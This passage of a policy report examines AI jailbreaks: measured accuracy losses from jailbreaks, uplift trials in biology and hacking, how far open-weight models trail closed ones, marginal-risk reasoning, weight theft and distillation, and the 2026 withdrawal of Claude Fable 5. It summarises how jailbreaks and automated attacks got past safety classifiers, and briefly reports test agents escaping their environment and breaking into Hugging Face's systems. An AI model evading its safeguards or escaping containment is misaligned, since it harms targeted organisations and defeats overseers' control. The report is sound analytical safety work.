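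The team avoided both problems by using questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and making models refuse them. They told some models not to discuss the subject and trained others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which set off the model's real safeguards. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, to check that odd wording alone did not cause the mistakes. They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated

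tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal does not count as a bad answer.

Jailbreaks varied widely in how much they reduced a model's accuracy. The worst cut accuracy on maths problems by 92%, while others barely reduced it. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time but lowered its accuracy by up to 26%, so a jailbreak's success rate was a poor guide to the quality of the answers. Larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 did not generally lose less accuracy than smaller ones, so there was no sign that the loss would disappear as models improve.

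### Stronger models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about newer models. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug bounty participants and professional red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best-scoring one for each jailbreak and test, as a careful attacker might.

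On average, jailbreaks cost Haiku 4.5 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, 7.7%. These are relative losses. In percentage points, the averages were 20.4 and 7.1. The five tests used multiple-choice questions, and the models scored as follows:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
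| Biology related to weapons (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology problems (VCT Text) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

On graduate-level science, Haiku's score fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a loss of 25.5 points, or 39.5% of its original score. Opus lost 5.1 points, or 5.5% of its original score. These percentages understate the damage, because each question has four options and random guessing would score about 25%. Haiku's lead over guessing shrank by 64%, from 39.6 points to 14.1, while Opus's shrank by only 8%.

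Most of Opus's average loss comes from the cloning test, and without that test the average loss is about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker would therefore often do better to jailbreak a strong model than to use a weaker one that needs no jailbreak.

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text. Weaker models often failed because they could not decode it, while stronger models could, which explains much of the trend. The two studies also used different jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses with methods in which another model rewrites the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates.

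Jailbreaks damaged reasoning more than recall. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on the graduate-level science test, where thinking before answering helped most, and 12.0% on the weapons-related biology test, where it hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differed in subject and length.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not beat the classifiers that Anthropic was using, so the average accuracy lost to them is weak evidence about attacks that work. The automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in February is more informative. It got 92–100% of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on three Claude models and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Versions that were better at fooling the classifier did not make the answers any worse. Some elaborate disguises also got through,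 but they reduced accuracy by roughly a third.

### A poor basis for a safety argument

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not rely on jailbreaks making it less capable. A developer that wants to claim a loss of capability should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The conclusion is convincing, especially since Anthropic would have benefited from the opposite result. The study covers only Claude models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, but developers have no good reason to assume that jailbreaks degrade harmful answers more.

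A small loss of accuracy from a jailbreak can still matter in a long project. If a model gets each step right 92.4% of the time, it gets all of ten independent steps right about 45% of the time. At 87.3% per step, this falls to about 26%. However, an attacker who can recognise mistakes can ask again, and an agent that tests its own work can retry failed steps.

Jailbreaks may also reduce a model's performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues applied nine jailbreaks to a biology research agent running on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Its average score fell by 40%, from 58.6% to about 35%. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks made for single questions, and a skilled attacker might adapt them better. The disguised attacks also left much of the agent's work readable, so a monitor could have stopped them.

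### Help compared with other tools

Exam scores do not show whether a person can do anything with the answers. Researchers test this by giving some volunteers a model and others only the internet. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measure uplift against what people can achieve with public tools:

uplift = success with the model − success with the best other tool

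Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a task with a search engine and a 17% chance with a jailbroken model, an uplift of 12 percentage points. If another model that needs no jailbreak would give the novice a 15% chance, the jailbreak adds only two points.

The choice of comparison can also make a result hard to interpret. Beam's developer asked 20 people to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the two groups and concluded that neither model materially helped novices. But because the study compared the models only with each other, it cannot show how much more either one helps than a search engine does.

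Early trials found that the models of the time gave little help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 100-participant OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage compared with the internet. RAND, a research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

Three later trials tested stronger models on biology and hacking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work in a real laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial that RAND ran for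 the UK AI Security Institute. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Trial | Participants | Safeguards on the models | Main result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, biology on a screen | 57 | The usual public safeguards | About 5% correct without a model, over 17% with one |
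| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 153 | No safety classifiers | 6.6% finished the core tasks without a model, 5.2% with one |
| Gupta and colleagues, written attack plans | 527 | Pre-release model, before added safeguards | Material uplift only for radiological weapons |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | 157 | The models' usual guardrails | Mostly no significant uplift for complete attacks |

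None of these trials tested a jailbreak. The laboratory trial comes closest to showing what an attacker could do with a biology jailbreak that doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because its models ran without safety classifiers.

### Biology on a screen

Zhang and colleagues gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of problems. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high as that of novices without models.

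The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so more skilled users could probably have got more out of them. Models brought no benefit on only one set of problems, which involved designing a virology experiment. The researchers suspect this is because everyone working on it had received the key scientific paper. Some model refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions make that result less certain, but it fits the idea that a model adds little for someone who already has the right document.

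Safeguards seem to have done little to stop these participants. Nearly 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure comes largely from what participants happened to write about their work, so some may have met refusals without mentioning them. The models also dated from mid-2025 or earlier, before Anthropic introduced the much broader biology filters on Fable 5.

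### Biology in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues asked people with very little laboratory experience to carry out tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study used a harmless virus and lasted eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Only four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access.

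So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers therefore pooled the results for all the tasks afterwards. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Models may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but they probably did not increase it tenfold.

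Other results also suggested that models helped modestly. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the tasks. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

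The result surprised people who had studied the question. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks.

Many commentators took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) shows that bad advice was also to blame. A team from SecureBio and RAND studied the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which 12 people with models had succeeded. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had chosen the right materials, so about 21% of them had succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had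 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which makes the success rate 41%.

Those 29 may have been unusually capable, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle badly written prompts better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift.

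### The gap between information and harm

Someone who wants to cause harm must also obtain materials, produce a weapon, deliver it and avoid getting caught. Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues faced fewer obstacles than a real attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or set up the lab.

Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the planning right and a 10% chance of completing each of the other three. The chance of completing all four is 0.02%. If a jailbroken model raises the chance of a sound plan to 80% but doesn't help with the other stages, the overall chance rises to 0.08%. That is four times higher, but still small for any one attacker. The increase matters more if many people try, or if the attacker already has the practical skills and lacks only the plan.

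Gupta and colleagues show that expert-sounding text can add little to a plan. Some participants planned without a model, some used one from the start, and others wrote a plan on their own and then revised it with a model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved a model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions.

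Experts rated the instructions in 69% of the chemical plans written with Amazon's model as expert level or better. Yet the model provided material uplift only for radiological plans, not chemical ones, and uplift was lowest in biology. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, repeat tests no longer found material uplift.

These results are estimates, since nobody carried out the plans. The participants were also novices, so the trial provides little evidence about trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can make better use of models because they know what to ask and can spot wrong answers. A jailbreak might therefore give a skilled attacker more practical help than it would give a novice, even though the novice has more to learn.

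### When agents do the work

In hacking, a model can carry out the attack as well as explain it. RAND's human trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, tested models as chatbots. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, and almost nobody completed the two harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for more technical participants.

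Guardrails hindered people but didn't fully stop them. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of all AI users, needed three or more follow-up messages.

RAND published a follow-up within a month of the human trial's publication. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. The user's lack of skill hardly limited the agent, although it had limited how much a chatbot could help in the human trial.

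This is the strongest reason to doubt reassuring results from older trials. It also makes jailbreaks more useful for hacking, because an agent can turn access to a model directly into a working attack. But the RAND challenges were easier than many real targets, since nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues point out that defenders can use AI too, and recommend tests with defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

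Agents have also improved at computer-based biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that they beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation tasks. Somebody still has to obtain the materials and run the equipment, but these gains mean that a novice's inability to ask good questions is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025.

Such changes can outpace trials with people. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and says that a trial of this size took four people more than a year. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the experiment ended. By then, Anthropic's strongest public model was Opus 4.6, while the newest Claude model in the trial was Opus 4.1.

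## What attackers can use instead

Safeguards on one model prevent harm only if attackers cannot get equally good help elsewhere. The main alternatives are closed models with weaker safeguards and open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that the Chinese open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5 in several simulated network attacks. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only six months earlier behind unusually broad filters.

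### The weakest provider

Timm and colleagues warn that attackers blocked by one model can "shop around" for another. In their July test, finding a universal jailbreak cost over a hundred times more on the best-defended models than on the weakest. An attacker willing to use any model needs to pay only the lowest price, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5. If SpaceXAI alone had raised its safeguards to the level of Fable 5's, the lowest price would have risen only to $278, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google had also done this, the lowest price would have risen above $14,000.

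Attackers can switch to a closed model with weaker safeguards without necessarily losing much capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index of general ability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.5, which withstood every combination in FAR.AI's test, scored 158.2, and the more weakly guarded Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6. The difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the two scores. The best open-weight model in the same data at the time scored 151.6, so a weakly guarded closed model was the better substitute.

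Attackers can easily switch models, as the hacker in the Cisco Talos logs did by moving to an uncensored one. But FAR.AI goes too far when it claims, in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that advanced AI as a whole is no safer than the weakest model. The weakest safeguards matter only on a model that can do the job. Some attackers also give up after a refusal, and those who try several companies give each of them a chance to notice.

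A common minimum standard would help most with this problem. A company that improves its safeguards when its rivals don't pays for them and annoys some customers, who can leave for a less cautious rival. If every company has to meet the same standard, none loses customers for doing so. Timm and colleagues argue that a minimum is also much easier to define than full security, because defining full security would require modelling many kinds of attacker in detail.

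The standard would have to cover nearly every capable model, since attackers would go to whichever company stayed outside it. It would also do little about models that people run themselves. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary testing framework so far does not cover open models.

### Safeguards that users can remove

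Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals and run it without classifiers or monitoring. One skilled person can also publish the altered model for others to use. This resembles posting a jailbreak, except that the developer cannot fix the copies or see who is using them.

Attackers may not need to alter the weights. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. According to *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks each succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every area. One was the public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, which worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and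 coding, so there was almost no jailbreak tax.

FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added classifiers or blocked a jailbreak that people had already shared on social media. The result therefore reflects badly on DeepSeek as a provider as well as on the model.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, resisted malicious prompts better. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports giving the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, then repeating them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions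 more often than US models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on the risk because it tested only what people can do with prompts.

A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This account and CAISI's could both be right, because hackers may know jailbreaks that CAISI did not try, and they can leave out the malicious wording that made the model refuse.

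Later models from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, resisted hacking requests even less. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking a simulated network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. AISI wrote that "we did not need to jailbreak or modify it" (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026).

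### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the delay by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this for hacking in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It used 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. The release dates in the CAISI and December AISI reports allow the same calculation:

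| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

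AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models got closer in early 2026. AISI judges that the delay has broadly held since July.

The choice of test affects these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, which may make some open-weight models look better than they are.

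A delay in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were much better at hacking than earlier closed models. Three months later, UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

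In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* later cited the Kimi K3 results as a sign that the threat might not justify the alarm. The results for K3.1 Pro have since weakened that argument. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin.

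Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 therefore delayed public access to this kind of attack capability by about five months. Today, an attacker targeting a similar network would gain little by spending days jailbreaking Fable 5 instead of downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. They might gain more by jailbreaking Fable 5.2, because closed models have improved since June.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. In July, AISI put the cost of a long run on one of its ranges at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker who pays a hosting company to run the model leaves records with the company, but running the largest models privately takes expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes the organization's August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up with the best models within a year. People who want to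 work unobserved on their own machine may therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests.

The hacking estimates do not measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biological weapons. On general science, the gap was already small in July. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of GPQA Diamond's graduate-level questions correctly, and Mythos Preview answered 92.9%. On a harder science test, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%. An attacker who mainly needs explanations of known science might lose little by using an open-weight model, unless its developer had kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data. An attacker who needs the model to solve new problems would probably lose more.

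### What a delay is worth

A delay is most valuable when defenders get the stronger model first and use it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods for directing them and filtering out useless reports. Other organisations would need similar skills to benefit as much.

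Suppose a new model can find a certain set of flaws, and defenders fix a share r of the remaining ones every month. When attackers get an equally good model after L months, the share of flaws still open to them is

(1 − r)^L

After a five-month delay, defenders who fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month leave 17% for attackers. Those who fix 5% a month leave 77%, and those who do nothing leave all of them.

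In August, Z.ai used a much shorter delay, holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks was long enough to warn people, but even at the faster rate above, defenders would still have 84% of the flaws left to fix.

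A fix also protects users only once they have installed it. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can see some fixes before Mozilla ships them in an update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3 in a controlled test. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack would have needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. When capable open-weight models are available, defenders who publish a fix but don't deliver it quickly can put their users in more danger.

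Advocates of open models reply that defenders can use them too. In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Mozilla's experience supports Delangue's argument for well-staffed software companies, but Papadatos is probably right about organisations that take months to install updates.

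By October, disclosures of serious flaws were arriving so fast that people began to call it "Black October". Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", since more people were trying to patch the internet. He also expected the growth in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If he is right, defenders will still be fixing the flaws found with one generation of models when attackers get the next generation.

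If defenders do nothing with the delay, it only postpones the harm. Even that has some value, because attackers will use older models for as long as closed developers stay ahead. The delay does little against someone who plans a single attack and is willing to wait five months. It may also help less in biology, where better vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on orders of synthetic DNA take longer to put in place than a software update.

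### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to make these comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that people should judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and older tools such as search engines already create. The framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
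2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk. Many of those studies showed that a model could give harmful help but did not test whether an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere.

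The steps can be applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open release. The threat might be a criminal with little skill who wants to break into a medium-sized company. Before November, they could use Kimi K3, which occasionally completed an attack on a weakly defended network. The company would have ordinary defences such as security software and staff who respond to alerts. AISI's results are evidence of added risk because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on better-defended networks. The company could reduce that risk by installing updates faster, but many companies won't. The main uncertainty is how well a simulated network represents a real one.

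One objection to the framework is that its baseline keeps moving. Suppose each of ten open releases raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the one before. Each developer can fairly say that its release made little difference, but together the releases raise the chance by 20 points. Comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival, would reveal the total increase.

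Critics also object to making opponents prove that an open release adds risk, because the clearest proof may come only after somebody has used the model to do harm. By then the developer cannot recall the weights, whereas a closed developer that underestimated a risk can still restrict access. That difference justifies asking for better evidence before an open release than before a closed one, even when the estimated risk is the same.

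The framework can also mislead when several companies apply it separately. If two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that safeguarding its own model would prevent nothing, since attackers would use the other. But if both added safeguards, attackers would lose help from both models. Regulators therefore need to assess what a common standard would prevent, not only what each company could prevent alone.

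The same comparison applies to a model's safeguards. A safeguard's benefit is the harm that would happen without it minus the harm that happens with it, and both amounts include harm attackers could do using alternatives. Anthropic already uses this reasoning in its draft severity scale for jailbreaks.

Anyone who argues that opening a model adds little risk because similar help is freely available must also accept that safeguards on an equally capable closed model prevent little. The argument doesn't justify opening a model that is well ahead of the alternatives. Defenders of closed access must accept that safeguards lose value as open-weight models catch up. Fable 5's hacking filters have prevented less since November than they did in June, but they still inconvenience honest users. Anthropic would have a good case for relaxing them where tests show that Kimi K3.1 Pro offers the same help,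 while keeping strict filters on newer models and in biology.

### Theft and copying

All of these estimates depend on the weights of closed models staying private. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need a jailbreak and doesn't have to wait, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

The size of the file gives developers some protection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief who could send 100 megabytes per second out of the data centre would need less than three hours to copy it. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from those machines to one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving staff much longer to notice. These figures are illustrative. A limit on traffic would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a drive.

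A government that stole a model's weights would probably keep them secret, since publishing them would also give them to its rivals. The theft would then help one powerful attacker without changing what ordinary criminals can use. If the thief or someone else leaked the weights, the effect would be the same as an open release, except that nobody would have chosen it or prepared for it.

Someone can copy a model without breaking in by asking it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The copy is usually imperfect, but it can pick up much of the original's skill without the original's classifiers. Anthropic's September report on misuse included an attempt to distill one of its Fable or Mythos models. If the copier publishes the new model's weights, distillation shortens the delay for everyone.

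Safeguards can limit what a model learns through distillation, because blocked answers never enter its training data. This might explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploits than the best US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason, but settling the question would require more detail about Moonshot's training methods. If Kimi K3 had this handicap, it did not last long, since K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges within months.

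A universal jailbreak would remove this protection for as long as it worked. Someone could use it to collect thousands of answers on a forbidden subject and train an open-weight model on them. Once that model was public, repairing the original's safeguards would not remove what the copy had learned. Monitors would have a good chance of noticing someone collecting so many forbidden answers. Copying general coding skill is harder to catch, because the questions look like those of millions of ordinary customers.

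## Which jailbreaks count as failure: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 with an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. They disagreed about how much a jailbreak has to unlock before a model's safeguards have failed. Officials thought any way around the safeguards of such a capable model counted as a failure. Anthropic thought the jailbreak mattered only if it gave attackers something that weaker models did not. A few weeks later, the company published a draft scale for measuring that difference.

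### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, which has fewer safeguards. A source close to the company said the government had known about the release in advance and not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to give security help that it should have refused, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the report reached the government. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. Amazon had invested at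 least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate the problem, although it also develops models of its own.

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without the government's approval. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even if they live in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

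Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

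The model came back with the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says Fable 5 may still answer in a very small share of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

### The officials' account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, and he thought it was hard to consider a bypass that let people use such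 a weapon minor.

Officials were also angry about how Anthropic had responded. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Sources close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said the first call had included no details of the problem.

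Some officials made a much stronger technical claim to Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If so, the jailbreak was close to universal for hacking, and Anthropic was wrong to call it narrow. But Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a single narrow jailbreak. Later descriptions of Amazon's report support Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow.

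However, the government's case doesn't depend on the stronger claim. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. This standard concerns what a model can do without its safeguards. A small gap in the safeguards of the most capable model could matter more than a complete break of a much weaker one, especially if nobody yet knows how far attackers can widen the gap.

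Officials also had to decide quickly. Let p be the chance that a reported bypass leads to the model's full abilities, H the harm that would follow before a repair, and C the cost of suspending the model while experts investigate. Suspending it is worthwhile if

p × H > C

With p at 5%, the suspension is justified only if the possible harm is more than 20 times its cost. Officials worried about attacks on banks could reasonably have thought it was. The calculation supports a short pause better than a long one, because the cost grows every day and the investigation should soon give a better estimate of p.

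The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. An official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which could happen within weeks. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not have made those systems more secure. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan write that the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the order was connected to those earlier disputes. Because the government may have had several motives, the order is weak evidence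 of how serious it thinks a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

### Anthropic's account

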